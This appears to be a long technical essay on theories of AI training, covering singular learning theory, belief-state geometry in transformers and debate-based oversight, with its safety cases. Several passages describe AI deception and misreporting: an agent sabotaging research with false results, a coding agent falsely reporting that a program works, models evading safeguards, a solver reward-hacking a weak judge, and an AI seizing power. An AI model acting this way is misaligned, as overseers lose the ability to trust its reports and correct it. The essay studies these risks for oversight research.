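Skalse considers a polynomial model with more parameters than it needs, in which the coefficient of x⁴ is the product of five parameters. Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. Skalse argues that the model will favour x⁴ over simpler curves through that point, because the five parameters can change in many ways while their product stays the same. The model meets the assumptions of singular learning theory but should generalise badly from small amounts of data.

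The example doesn't quite work as it stands. Given enough varied data, each of the five coefficients adds exactly 1/2 to λ, however many parameters go into it and whatever value it has to take. So λ is 5/2 for every polynomial the model can express. But a different model makes Skalse's point with only two parameters:

f(x) = a + (1 + b³)x⁴

If the true function is x⁴, the best weights are a = 0 and b = 0. The loss near them behaves like a² + b⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the true function is the constant 1, the best weights are a = 1 and b = −1. The loss near them is quadratic in every direction, so λ = 1. Because its λ is lower, x⁴ is simpler than the constant 1 for this model.

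In a comment replying to Skalse, Murfet said he wasn't sure which function had the lower λ in the original example, but he agreed that models of the kind Skalse had in mind exist. In his view they don't count against the theory, because λ measures how much information it takes to refine a particular model's weights once they are nearly right, not how simple a function is in itself. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, is closer to a measure of a function's simplicity.

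Murfet then separated two questions that people often conflate. The first is how models with far more parameters than they seem to need can generalise at all. He thinks SLT nearly explains this, if some open points about Bayesian learning and large n work out. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. Murfet granted that SLT in its current form gives no deep reason for this, and that an explanation would need something specific to neural networks. Skalse replied that this was basically his criticism. Murfet also accepted that some introductions to SLT had left readers thinking it had settled both questions. He saw its value in understanding transitions and the structure that emerges in training, and Skalse also thought it could help there.

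Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to a different claim in Skalse's post, that SLT ignores both the prior and the way a model's parameters map to functions. λ depends on that map, as well as on the prior and the data, and this is the only reason an odd model can have odd coefficients. Foré is right about the definition, but in practice we can't tell from the general theorems what a network favours until someone works out λ for that architecture and that data.

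Skalse prefers to study the map from weights to functions directly. He argues that simple functions take up far more of a neural network's weight space than complex ones, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like picking weights at random from those that fit the data. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes a related argument without SLT, that a preference for small weights is already a strong preference for functions with short programs.

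All of these approaches need a definition of "simple". *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor, including a deep network, has a bias towards simplicity relative to some way of describing hypotheses. So the claim that networks favour simple functions is uninformative until someone specifies the standard of simplicity. The bracket checkers suggest that this standard may differ between networks.

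### A link to the shortest program

Troiani and Murfet have since connected the two notions of simplicity, starting from the Solomonoff distribution. This distribution gives each string of data the probability that a universal computer running a program of random bits will produce output that begins with that string. Strings with short programs are more likely, so minus the logarithm of this probability works as a measure of how briefly a computer could describe the data.

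In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), they take a statistical model and construct a single program that imitates a Bayesian learner using it. The program picks a small cell of weight space at random according to the prior, outputs data from the model at those weights, and keeps dividing the cell more finely as the output gets longer. The universal computer will sometimes run this program by chance, which puts a limit on how improbable the data can be. For data that meet the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, it follows that

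description length ≤ nL + λ log n + a constant

leaving out a smaller log log n term. The constant covers the length of the program, including its description of the model.

So if a model fits some data with a low λ, those data have a correspondingly short description in an absolute sense, once the description of the model itself is included. The converse doesn't follow, since the constant function in the two-parameter model above has a very short program but the higher λ. And if a short program can print the best weights exactly, describing the data using those weights has a fixed overhead, which is less than λ log n once n is large enough. The result connects the theories, but it doesn't make λ a reliable guide to which of two functions has the shorter program, so it doesn't answer Skalse's objection.

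### Two missing pieces

Vanessa Kosoy, who runs a separate research programme aimed at guarantees, reviewed the developmental interpretability agenda and called it one of the most interesting in alignment. But Kosoy thought SLT lacked two key pieces. One is a link from ideal Bayesian inference, which requires far too much computation to carry out, to gradient descent or another practical algorithm. The other is an account of what distinguishes neural networks from singular models in general. Kosoy wrote that with both, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning.

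A standard argument for the first link relies on the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step, so the weights jitter as the loss falls. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which the jittering weights would eventually behave like samples from a version of the Bayesian posterior. The steps and batches have to be small, and the noise has to be about the same in every direction and everywhere in weight space. Real gradient noise is less uniform than that. Even when the conditions hold, this could take longer than any training run. Kosoy suggested that some geometric quantity might determine how long it takes, much as λ determines how much data a Bayesian learner needs.

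Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, makes the most direct progress on this piece. The paper studies a learner that has reached zero loss and keeps moving under small random noise. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero wherever x = 0 or y = 0, so the best weights form two crossing lines. On the line y = 0, λ is 1/2, and on the line x = 0, where the loss rises more gently to either side, λ is 1/4. Larsson calculates informally that a learner that starts on y = 0 will wander until it reaches the crossing point and then stay on x = 0 for good. Larsson also proves a more general result about the mathematical form that describes such motion. It suggests that the learner will move to sets of weights with successively lower λ, until it reaches the lowest λ it can without leaving zero loss.

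This gives a reason why noisy gradient descent might favour low-λ solutions without doing Bayesian inference, but it isn't yet a theorem about how networks train. Larsson assumes that the noise is equal in all directions and that the loss has no kinks, which rules out networks using ReLU, a very common activation function. The paper also leaves open whether the real process converges to the limiting one. It covers movement among solutions that fit equally well, not the trade-off between accuracy and complexity that Carroll and colleagues studied. Larsson's learner can also reach only regions connected to where it started, while a Bayesian learner can put its probability on the best region anywhere in weight space.

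Skalse thinks this gap isn't a significant problem, because gradient descent has behaved quite like Bayesian sampling in experiments. Murfet told Skalse that he probably saw the gap as bigger than Skalse did. The bracket checkers give some reason to side with Murfet. Counting and nesting fit the training data equally well, so if their coefficients differed by even 1/2, the posterior after a million strings would put about 1,000 times as much weight on the rule with the lower coefficient. A Bayesian learner would then almost always learn the same rule, but in the experiment the rule a network learned depended partly on the random seed. Perhaps the two coefficients are nearly equal, or the terms left out of the formula are large. If neither is true, those networks were not sampling from the posterior.

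Recent papers still treat the link between singular learning theory and SGD training as unproven. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to the stages seen in SGD training. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, invites mathematicians to study which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the data.

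Researchers have made less progress on Kosoy's other piece. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, studies the coefficients of deep linear networks and of ReLU networks with three layers, counting the input and output. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper-bound formula for other three-layer networks, after an earlier bound was found to be far from some known values. These results are useful, but transformers are much more complicated than these networks, and upper bounds on two coefficients don't establish which is lower.

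### When the data run out before the limit arrives

Watanabe's formula becomes exact as n goes to infinity while the number of weights stays fixed. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that real networks may be nowhere near that limit, even if they learn in a perfectly Bayesian way. They have a very large number of weights, and in the worst case the data needed to approach the limit would grow exponentially with some power of that number. Vaintrob also stresses that the theory depends on an exact singularity, which almost any small imperfection destroys.

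This can happen with a single weight w. If the loss is w⁴, λ is 1/4. If it is w⁴ + 0.001w², λ is 1/2, because the second term is larger when w is very close to zero. But it is larger only when w is within about 0.03 of zero, and it takes around a million samples for differences that small to matter. With less data, the learner behaves as though λ were 1/4, so the true coefficient of 1/2 is the wrong one to use.

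The standard estimator would also return about 1/4 here if nβ were 30, the value Carroll and colleagues used. They chose the highest value that gave stable estimates. The theory recommends n/log n, which is already over 1,000 for 10,000 samples. An estimate like this can be useful, perhaps more useful than the true λ, but it describes the network at one level of precision and isn't the λ in Watanabe's theorem.

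Vaintrob concedes that worst cases often don't occur in practice, so much of his argument rests on examples. In one, a learner approximates a large matrix of weights by multiplying two smaller ones. The correct Bayesian answer depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure the strengths of the separate patterns in it. SLT gives the right answer if some of these values are exactly zero and there is enough data to distinguish the rest from zero. Vaintrob reports that in trained networks they tend to shrink gradually instead, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α) for α between about 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the 100th is 16% of the largest and the 1,000th is 6%, with no gap after which the rest could be treated as zero. Vaintrob finds that imposing a cut-off gives the wrong rate of growth for the free energy.

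His other example is networks that learn modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. An analysis using methods from physics accurately predicted their Bayesian behaviour. To a first approximation, each neuron's weights are a random draw from the same distribution, and the free energy comes from the number of neurons rather than from any singularity.

For Murfet, whether the large-n formula applies is an empirical question. He told Skalse that he and his colleagues had been pleasantly surprised by how well it worked at fairly small n in a toy model, and that whether it applies to large language models remained open. This is compatible with Vaintrob's objection, since one would expect a toy model with few weights to approach the limit at the smallest n.

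Vaintrob admires much of the experimental work done under the name of SLT. He thinks quantities like λ̂ are worth measuring and track what networks learn, but that ideas from statistical physics explain them better than singularities do. If he is right, researchers could keep using the measurements to monitor training, because monitoring needs only a reliable correlation, but they could not cite Watanabe's theorem as proof that the measurements will keep working in a larger model.

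### What a guarantee would still need

A guarantee built on the free energy formula would need bounds on the formula's error at realistic amounts of data, a proof that the training method follows the formula, and coefficients for the architecture in use. None of these exists for a large transformer. Even with all three, the formula would only identify the region where training is likely to end up, and someone would still have to show that the networks in that region behave safely.

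SLT includes a theorem about generalisation. Foré notes that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new samples is about λ/n, which is only 0.0002 with λ = 20 and 100,000 training samples. But this is an average, and it applies only to new samples from the same source as the training data, so for the bracket checker it would not cover strings like ")(".

The formula suggests that trainers have the most control through the loss. A difference in loss counts in proportion to n, while a difference in λ counts only in proportion to log n, which is why a loss advantage of 0.01 overcame a gap of 15 in λ in the example above. If the owner of the checker adds enough strings like ")(" to the training data, counting will have a higher loss than nesting, and as n grows this will soon outweigh any plausible difference in λ. Trainers can't do this for situations they can't reproduce in training, such as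 a real opportunity to seize power. In those cases the safe and unsafe solutions may have the same loss, and the outcome then depends on λ and on the terms that the formula leaves out, which nobody can yet calculate for a large network.

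## What computational mechanics predicts about trained models

Computational mechanics describes what an ideal predictor has to track, rather than which solution a learner will favour, which is the subject of singular learning theory. An ideal predictor has to track a belief state, which is its probabilities over the hidden states of the process that generates the data. Language models are first trained to predict the next token, so the theory has an obvious application to them.

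### Why a predictor needs a belief state

Suppose a machine repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen by a fair coin flip. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses this process as its introductory example. It is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and prints a token at each move. Its three states can be called Zero, One and Flip, after what the machine is about to print. A reader who starts at a random point can't tell which state the machine is in, so the reader's first belief state assigns probability 1/3 to each.

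Then the machine prints a 1. It can't have been in Zero. It may have been in One, which always prints a 1 and leads to Flip, and the probability of that is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Or it may have been in Flip, which prints a 1 half the time and leads to Zero, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. These add up to 1/2, and dividing by that total gives the new belief state, 2/3 for Flip and 1/3 for Zero. In general,

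η′ = ηTₓ / sum(ηTₓ)

where η is the old belief state written as a row of numbers, and Tₓ is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state while printing token x. Repeating the calculation gives these belief states:

| Text so far | Zero | One | Flip | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
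| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After "10" and after "01", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a reader who cared only about that token could treat the two cases as the same. But if the next token is 0 in both cases, the one after it is certain to be 1 following "100" and 0 following "010", and a reader who had merged the cases would have to guess between them.

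A predictor can safely merge two pasts only if they give the same probabilities for the whole future. Cosma Shalizi and Jim Crutchfield proved a general version of this in 2001. It applies directly to a network that carries one internal state forward from token to token. But a transformer can look back at the earlier text, so it could ignore the difference between "10" and "01" at first and work it out once the third token arrives. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious, and suggest that the information distinguishing such pasts should be somewhere in the layers at each position.

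The theorem also covers what information a predictor has, but not how the predictor stores that information. Shai told Filan he had no good explanation for why belief states appeared in such a simple, linear form.

### A fractal predicted in advance

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and outputs A, B or C at each step. With their settings, the hidden state stays the same 90% of the time, and the letter matches the new state 85% of the time. A reader's belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Each letter moves the belief towards one corner, which maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Three letters give three copies, the next letter gives three smaller copies inside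 each, and so on. The belief states a reader can reach therefore form a fractal, which the researchers could draw without looking inside any network.

They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter from up to ten letters of context. The model got only the letters, never the hidden states. At each position, a transformer holds a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In this model the list had 64 entries. For every possible input, the researchers recorded the list a after the last layer and calculated the correct belief state b. They then looked for a single matrix W and vector c that made

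b ≈ Wa + c

as nearly true as possible for all inputs at once. When they plotted the results in the triangle, they closely resembled the predicted fractal.

The regression is unlikely to have found a pattern that isn't there. W and c contain 195 numbers, and there are 88,572 different strings of one to ten letters. When the researchers fitted the map on a random 20% of the data, its error on the rest was similar to that of the full fit. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fitted points all landed at the centre of the triangle. The mean squared error also fell during training, so the shape didn't come from the architecture alone.

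Still, the fractal is weaker evidence for belief states than it looks, because any competent model has to work out the next-letter probabilities, and in Mess3 these determine the belief state exactly, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. For example, the chance that the next letter is A is about 0.11 + 0.66p, where p is the probability of the hidden state that usually prints A.

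The 2024 paper's other experiment is a better test. Its process prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. A reader can reach 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The researchers could not recover the belief states from the last layer or any other single layer, but they could from all the layers combined. Differences in next-token probabilities accounted for only 31% of the variation in the distances between the model's representations, so the model represented more than next-token probabilities. The theory can explain why the last layer lost the distinctions between belief states that give the same next-token probabilities, since the model uses that layer only to produce the next token. But Shai told Filan that the researchers had not been looking for this result, so the explanation came afterwards.

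### From toy processes towards real text

Belief updating proceeds one token at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism processes all positions in parallel and can only add up contributions from earlier ones. Simplex's July 2025 progress report describes how the group worked out the best approximation to a belief state that a model could build under this restriction. For Mess3, the approximation often has quite a different shape from the full fractal. The group then examined activations after the first attention layer, before the next component had processed them, and found roughly the restricted shape, with some deviations it could not yet explain. This result is a more demanding success than finding the original fractal, because the theory of ideal prediction alone would not have revealed this intermediate step.

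The group also used belief states to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. If training data come from many sources, a good predictor has to infer both which source produced the prompt and that source's hidden state. In one toy case, the sources are 29 coins with chances of heads from 1/30 to 29/30, and the prompt is a series of flips of the fair coin. Before the first flip, the ideal prediction is 50% heads, with a loss of 1 bit. After one head, the coins biased towards heads become more likely, so the ideal predictor gives another head a probability of about 66%. Its expected loss rises to about 1.07 bits, then falls back towards 1 after more flips. Trained networks showed the same temporary rise. How a model handles a task in its prompt can therefore depend on the other sources in its training data.

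Shai told Filan that the smallest process that could generate all the data on the internet would be far too large for the residual stream of even the biggest model to represent in full. Models trained on real text must therefore use some kind of compression, and in 2024 the founders did not know what kind.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer. The researchers ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. Tracking the joint state of all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each one separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained transformers used about 10, and larger ones with room for all 242 behaved similarly. When the processes depended on one another, tracking them separately lost some accuracy, but the models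 still started that way and added dimensions later. These results make it more plausible that large models contain belief states, but those states may be simplified versions of the ideal ones, with errors that the theory of ideal prediction doesn't describe.

In September 2026, Balcells and colleagues, a group that includes both founders, extended this work to real language models. They gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters produced by 40 hidden Markov models. Most of these processes were new, so the language models had probably never seen them. Linear maps recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that encoded one belief state with the values for another, the models' outputs shifted to match the inserted state. Inserting random belief states had no such effect.

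The high R² values are partly misleading, because linear maps still recovered much of the full process's belief state for most of the processes when Balcells and colleagues used prompts in which each letter depended on at most the letter before. The difference in R² between these prompts and the real ones is better evidence, and it varied across processes roughly as the theory predicts. They also chose processes that the models could predict well, and they leave open whether the part of the belief state that goes beyond the next token affects any later prediction.

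The fit is weaker for text that looks natural. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a corpus shaped by a hidden variable with eight values. A linear map from the best single layer recovered the ideal observer's belief state with an R² of 0.49. Its top prediction for the hidden value was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so there is no correct belief state to fit a map to. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) instead searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for shapes that belief states could form. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson took 16,384 such directions from one layer, grouped those that wrote to similar parts of the residual stream, and looked for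 groups whose combined activity on web text filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. Thirteen groups looked promising.

A triangle can appear even if the model isn't tracking a mixture of possibilities, because several directions may each cover a different part of it. In that case, the best single direction should predict the next token about as well as the position in the triangle does. Levinson compared the two on 50 tokens per group. Position did better in five of the 13 groups, either near the corners or in the interior, and in two groups it did better in both places. In the listed results, position did not do better in any of the three groups that Levinson had assembled at random, but according to one caption, it did in one of them.

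Levinson also tried pushing activations towards a particular corner, to see whether the text changed accordingly. Levinson could not do this for four of the five groups that had passed the prediction test, because the meaning of their corners was not clear enough. The fifth seemed to track grammatical person (I, you, or he and she). It scored 0.419, the highest of any group, but one random group scored 0.358. The fifth group's predictive advantage also disappeared inside the triangle, where a belief state should matter most. Levinson, whose work Simplex supported, calls the evidence preliminary. Researchers seem to have found belief states in language models reading artificial sequences, and possible signs of them in one model reading ordinary text.

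### How this is supposed to make AI safer

On their home page as of February 2026, Simplex's founders wrote, "We believe that understanding intelligence is safety". They reason that without such understanding, people can't reliably monitor or control AI systems, or think clearly about what they are doing. The MATS page for their mentoring stream, *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*, gives their aim as to "discover what AI systems are thinking". Astera, their funder, reports in *AI Safety* that the group is now scaling its approach to frontier systems and building tools to find structure without labels. An outside review, *Representation structure and geometry*, adds the further step of using what such tools find to guide training.

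Riechers gave Mahalingam the most specific account of the link to safety. He said that some AI systems evade safeguards and that others give plausible explanations that don't match their reasoning. He thinks that without understanding the geometry of a model's activations, "we're largely blind to the system's intentions".

If a coding agent reports that its program works while its internal belief state gives a 95% chance that the program is faulty, someone who could read that belief state would catch the discrepancy. The machine that prints 0s and 1s shows why looking inside could help. An ideal predictor gives the same output after "10" as after "01", but its belief states differ in a way that matters one token later, and no one watching only the output could tell them apart before then.

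To detect a false report from the coding agent, researchers would have to find where it represents whether the program is faulty, show that it uses this representation, and show that their reading of it stays accurate when the report is false. Balcells and colleagues did the first two for artificial sequences. None of these experiments could test the third, because the models only output their predictions and made no separate report that could be false.

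Riechers also told Filan that the research has a use that doesn't depend on reading any particular model: a better understanding might show that AI development will go very badly whatever people do to fix the models, which would be worth knowing when deciding whether to continue. Shai hoped the research would lead to better benchmarks for interpretability tools. The toy processes already serve as benchmarks to some extent, since Levinson first tried the search method on a small transformer whose true belief states were known. The method found all five component processes, with an average R² of 0.61.

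### Beliefs and aims

Knowing a system's belief state doesn't reveal what it is trying to do, just as a burglar and a security guard can agree about which windows are unlocked but have different goals. Filan raised a version of this problem with the founders, pointing out that their theory is about inferring what an outside process will do, while AI systems also act on the world and change it. Riechers replied that there was preliminary work on systems that take inputs and produce outputs, but that it needed a lot more development.

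Some of that development has now happened. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the joint record of two simple agents, each responding to the other's last action. A linear map recovered an ideal observer's belief about each agent's hidden state with an R² of at least 0.992. They also replaced the belief about one agent while leaving the other unchanged, which moved the model's predictions about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. This didn't work for every process they tried.

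These agents are small machines with inputs, outputs and a memory, but no goals. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process of this kind can be split into two interacting agents, whatever produced it. So being able to describe a system as interacting agents isn't evidence that anything in it has goals.

Simplex's work on in-context learning comes closer to the question of goals. People's reasons for writing affect what they write next, so a good predictor of text should represent the writer's aims as part of the hidden state. The progress report compares the sources in a model's training data to personas, and a prompt to evidence about which persona is writing. On this account, a language model represents many people's aims, including those of burglars and guards. The theory of prediction doesn't settle which of these aims the model will act on when someone gives it tools.

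### After reinforcement learning

The argument for belief states assumes that training rewards accurate prediction. But developers train most advanced models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for what they produce. A belief state still contains everything about the past that a system needs to act well, but the system may no longer need all of it. If the same action is best after two different pasts, a system that only has to choose actions can treat those pasts as the same, even if they lead to different futures. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect full belief states in a model after heavy reinforcement learning.

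MATS lists interpretability of reinforcement-learning models among the stream's possible projects, so the founders evidently regard this as open. Simplex's home page also describes a workshop paper's finding that reasoning ability can arise from minimal, interpretable changes to a model's weights. If that is typical, much of the structure from earlier training may survive. But a small change could also leave a model's beliefs intact and alter how it uses them, in which case someone could read those beliefs perfectly and still miss the change.

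### Inputs the process never produces

Simplex's 2024 funding proposal names three ways the approach could fail. Real models don't predict optimally, the methods might not scale to frontier models, and much of what matters might depend on details of the architecture. The founders wrote that, in the worst case, this dependence on architecture would make their approach useless for interpretability.

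For unfamiliar inputs, the architecture problem is the most important of these. By July 2025, Simplex had concluded that the training data largely determine how a model behaves on similar inputs, but that its behaviour on other inputs also depends on its architecture. The bracket checkers fit this view, since the rule they learned depended partly on their number of layers.

The belief-update formula is undefined for sequences that the data source can't produce. The machine that prints a 0, a 1 and a coin flip can never print "000". After "00", the belief state is certain that a 1 comes next, so if a 0 arrives, the formula divides zero by zero. A transformer trained on this machine's output would still produce some prediction after "000", but the theory of ideal prediction doesn't determine which one. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) makes a similar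 objection, that analysing an ideal learner doesn't predict whether or how a model will generalise to states absent from its training.

Simplex's reply so far is a hypothesis about two processes with the same hidden structure, one printing As and Bs and the other Xs and Ys. A transformer could learn each separately or learn that they share a structure. The founders expect that if the model's two internal geometries line up, it will also predict well on strings that mix all four letters, which it has never seen, and that if the geometries lie at right angles, it won't. Shai suggested to Filan that a shortage of space might force large models to overlap such geometries, and that this could explain some of their ability to generalise. If the hypothesis holds up, researchers could use a model's activations on familiar inputs to predict how it will treat a new kind of input. For example, they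 could predict how a bracket checker would treat ")(" without running it on that string.

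## Theory of training as a premise in a safety guarantee

If researchers could predict which rule a bracket checker will learn, they could use the prediction as a step in a proof. Suppose the owner trains a checker on data that include every string of up to 40 brackets. Only the nesting rule gets all of them right, so the owner can prove that if training finds a rule with no errors on these data, the checker will never fail on a string of up to 40 brackets. The proof is almost trivial because it assumes the hard part, which is that training finds such a rule. A one-layer network may be unable to represent nesting at all, in which case the theorem would still be true but the checker would make errors.

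Some researchers hope to give advanced AI a guarantee with the same structure. A theorem would show that a model is safe if training reaches a certain state. The guarantee would also require showing that training reaches that state, which a descriptive theory of training could do. This is the most precise version of the claim that descriptive theory is a stepping stone to guarantees.

### A game in which honesty should pay

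The owner of the checker knows the right answer for every string, but people may not know the right answer for harder tasks, such as reviewing a large program. Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding AI systems correctly for work that people can't check directly. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, is one of the main approaches. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides who wins. In the recursive form, the defender splits its claim into smaller claims, the attacker picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can easily check what remains. A dispute about a large program might come down to which version of a library it uses.

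A dishonest defender can exploit the recursion. Suppose the defender claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The defender divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but neither can factor it, so the attacker doesn't know which claim to dispute and will probably pick a true one. Beth Barnes found this problem, called the obfuscated arguments problem, in experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics questions, as Irving recalled on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

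*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the attacker doesn't have to find the flaw. The defender, now called the prover, still splits its claim into smaller ones, and the attacker, now called the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and bets on whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They debate that claim in the same way, and in the last round human judgement settles the bet. In the primes example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't find a claim on which this is badly wrong, so its bets earn very little.

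### What the theorem proves

The theorem depends on how much small errors in an argument's claims can affect its conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if errors of up to δ in the probability of each smaller claim change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρδ. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug found that it works. If two-thirds of them did, ρ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 did, ρ is 50, because one mistaken study would reverse the result.

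For questions drawn at random from a fixed source, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that:

- on nearly all questions, the prover has a stable argument available and can correctly answer every smaller claim in it
- human judgement is right about the claims in the last round
- training has reached an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium

In this kind of equilibrium, the estimator's reply to the prover is almost the best possible, and the prover couldn't gain much by changing its strategy once the estimator adapted. The theorem shows that the prover then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is how far the assumptions may be from holding exactly.

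The 5 in the bound 5ε comes from comparing two payoffs. Let R = 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. An honest prover can earn at least R − 2εR on average, where the 2εR allows for the rare questions on which it has no suitable argument. If a prover answers a fraction w of the questions wrongly, a good enough estimator can keep its payoff to at most (1 − w)R + εR. At the approximate equilibrium, each player falls short of its best play by less than εR. The prover's payoff is therefore above R − 3εR and below (1 − w)R + 2εR, which is possible only if w is less than 5ε.

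With ρ = 4 and d = 5, R is 1/4,096. To prove that the prover is right more than 95% of the time, ε has to be 1%. Each player must then be within about 0.0000024 of its best payoff, in a game where the last round alone can add up to 1 to the payoff. If payoffs typically varied by 0.1 from one debate to the next, measuring a difference that small would take more than a billion debates. Training might well produce honest provers without getting that close to equilibrium, but the theorem wouldn't apply to them.

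### From the theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what a developer would have to show beyond the theorem. Its example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger the paper considers is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

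| Step in the argument | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power could play the equilibrium | Proof |
| Near the equilibrium, the agent's answers are mostly correct | Proof, with assumptions about stability and human judgement |
| Training has settled | Observation that further training brings little improvement |
| Training has settled near the equilibrium | Mostly assumption |
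| The error rate stays low in deployment | Continued training through debates about the agent's work |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | Limits on what the agent can do from the datacentre |

Buhl and colleagues use the term "asymptotic guarantee" a little more loosely than Resolution does, for any argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. They conclude that this argument isn't strong with current techniques.

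Even the proved steps concern a narrow kind of honesty, which Buhl and colleagues define as giving correct answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can play honestly and still reveal information they shouldn't in the transcript. A developer would need a separate argument that this won't happen.

### Whether training can reach the equilibrium

Proving that a good strategy exists does not mean that training can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by describing a gradient descent process that would construct one. Each step uses the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to work out, so they note that the process "cannot be run". Real training would have to find such an estimator without knowing those answers. The proof does limit how large the estimator has to be, but the limit includes a factor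 of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong even in a small case. The debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. The defender picks an answer and one of two arguments. If it picks the strong argument, the judge rules for the true answer, whatever the attacker replies. If it picks the weak one, the judge accepts whatever the attacker says. The defender doesn't know which argument is strong, so it starts at random and changes its choice only when it loses.

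A quarter of the time, the defender starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the attacker always agrees with the defender, the defender wins every round and gives the wrong answer forever. It never learns that the right answer with the strong argument would have beaten any attacker. Always agreeing is optimal for an attacker that aims to minimise its losses in the worst case, because every attacker loses every round to a perfect defender.

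Lechner and colleagues fix this example by scoring the attacker only on the rounds it could have won. In another of their examples, opposing debaters can still answer half of the questions wrongly even with this fix, while debaters that cooperate to learn what the judge will accept make at most one mistake.

Training two players against each other also raises a problem that doesn't arise with one. Suppose the prover chooses a number x and the estimator a number y, both between −1 and 1. The prover tries to raise the product xy, and the estimator tries to lower it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same moment, then

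x ← x + ηy and y ← y − ηx

and x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. However small the learning rate is, the players spiral away from the equilibrium until they hit the limits. But if the estimator adapts fully before each of the prover's steps, it chooses y = −1 whenever x is positive and y = 1 whenever x is negative. This pushes the prover back to within one step of 0. For much the same reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

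In its learning-theory agenda, UK AISI asks whether anyone can derive a critical learning rate for debate that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. No such rate exists in the toy game when the players update simultaneously, so a useful answer would probably have to cover the order of the updates as well as their size. Watanabe's free energy formula doesn't apply directly, because it describes one learner with a fixed source of data, whereas in debate each player's progress changes the other's data. UK AISI lists extending theories of training to such shifting data as an open question.

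Experiments give some idea of what real training produces. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the solver trained against the judge alone, it learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. Also training the same model as a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

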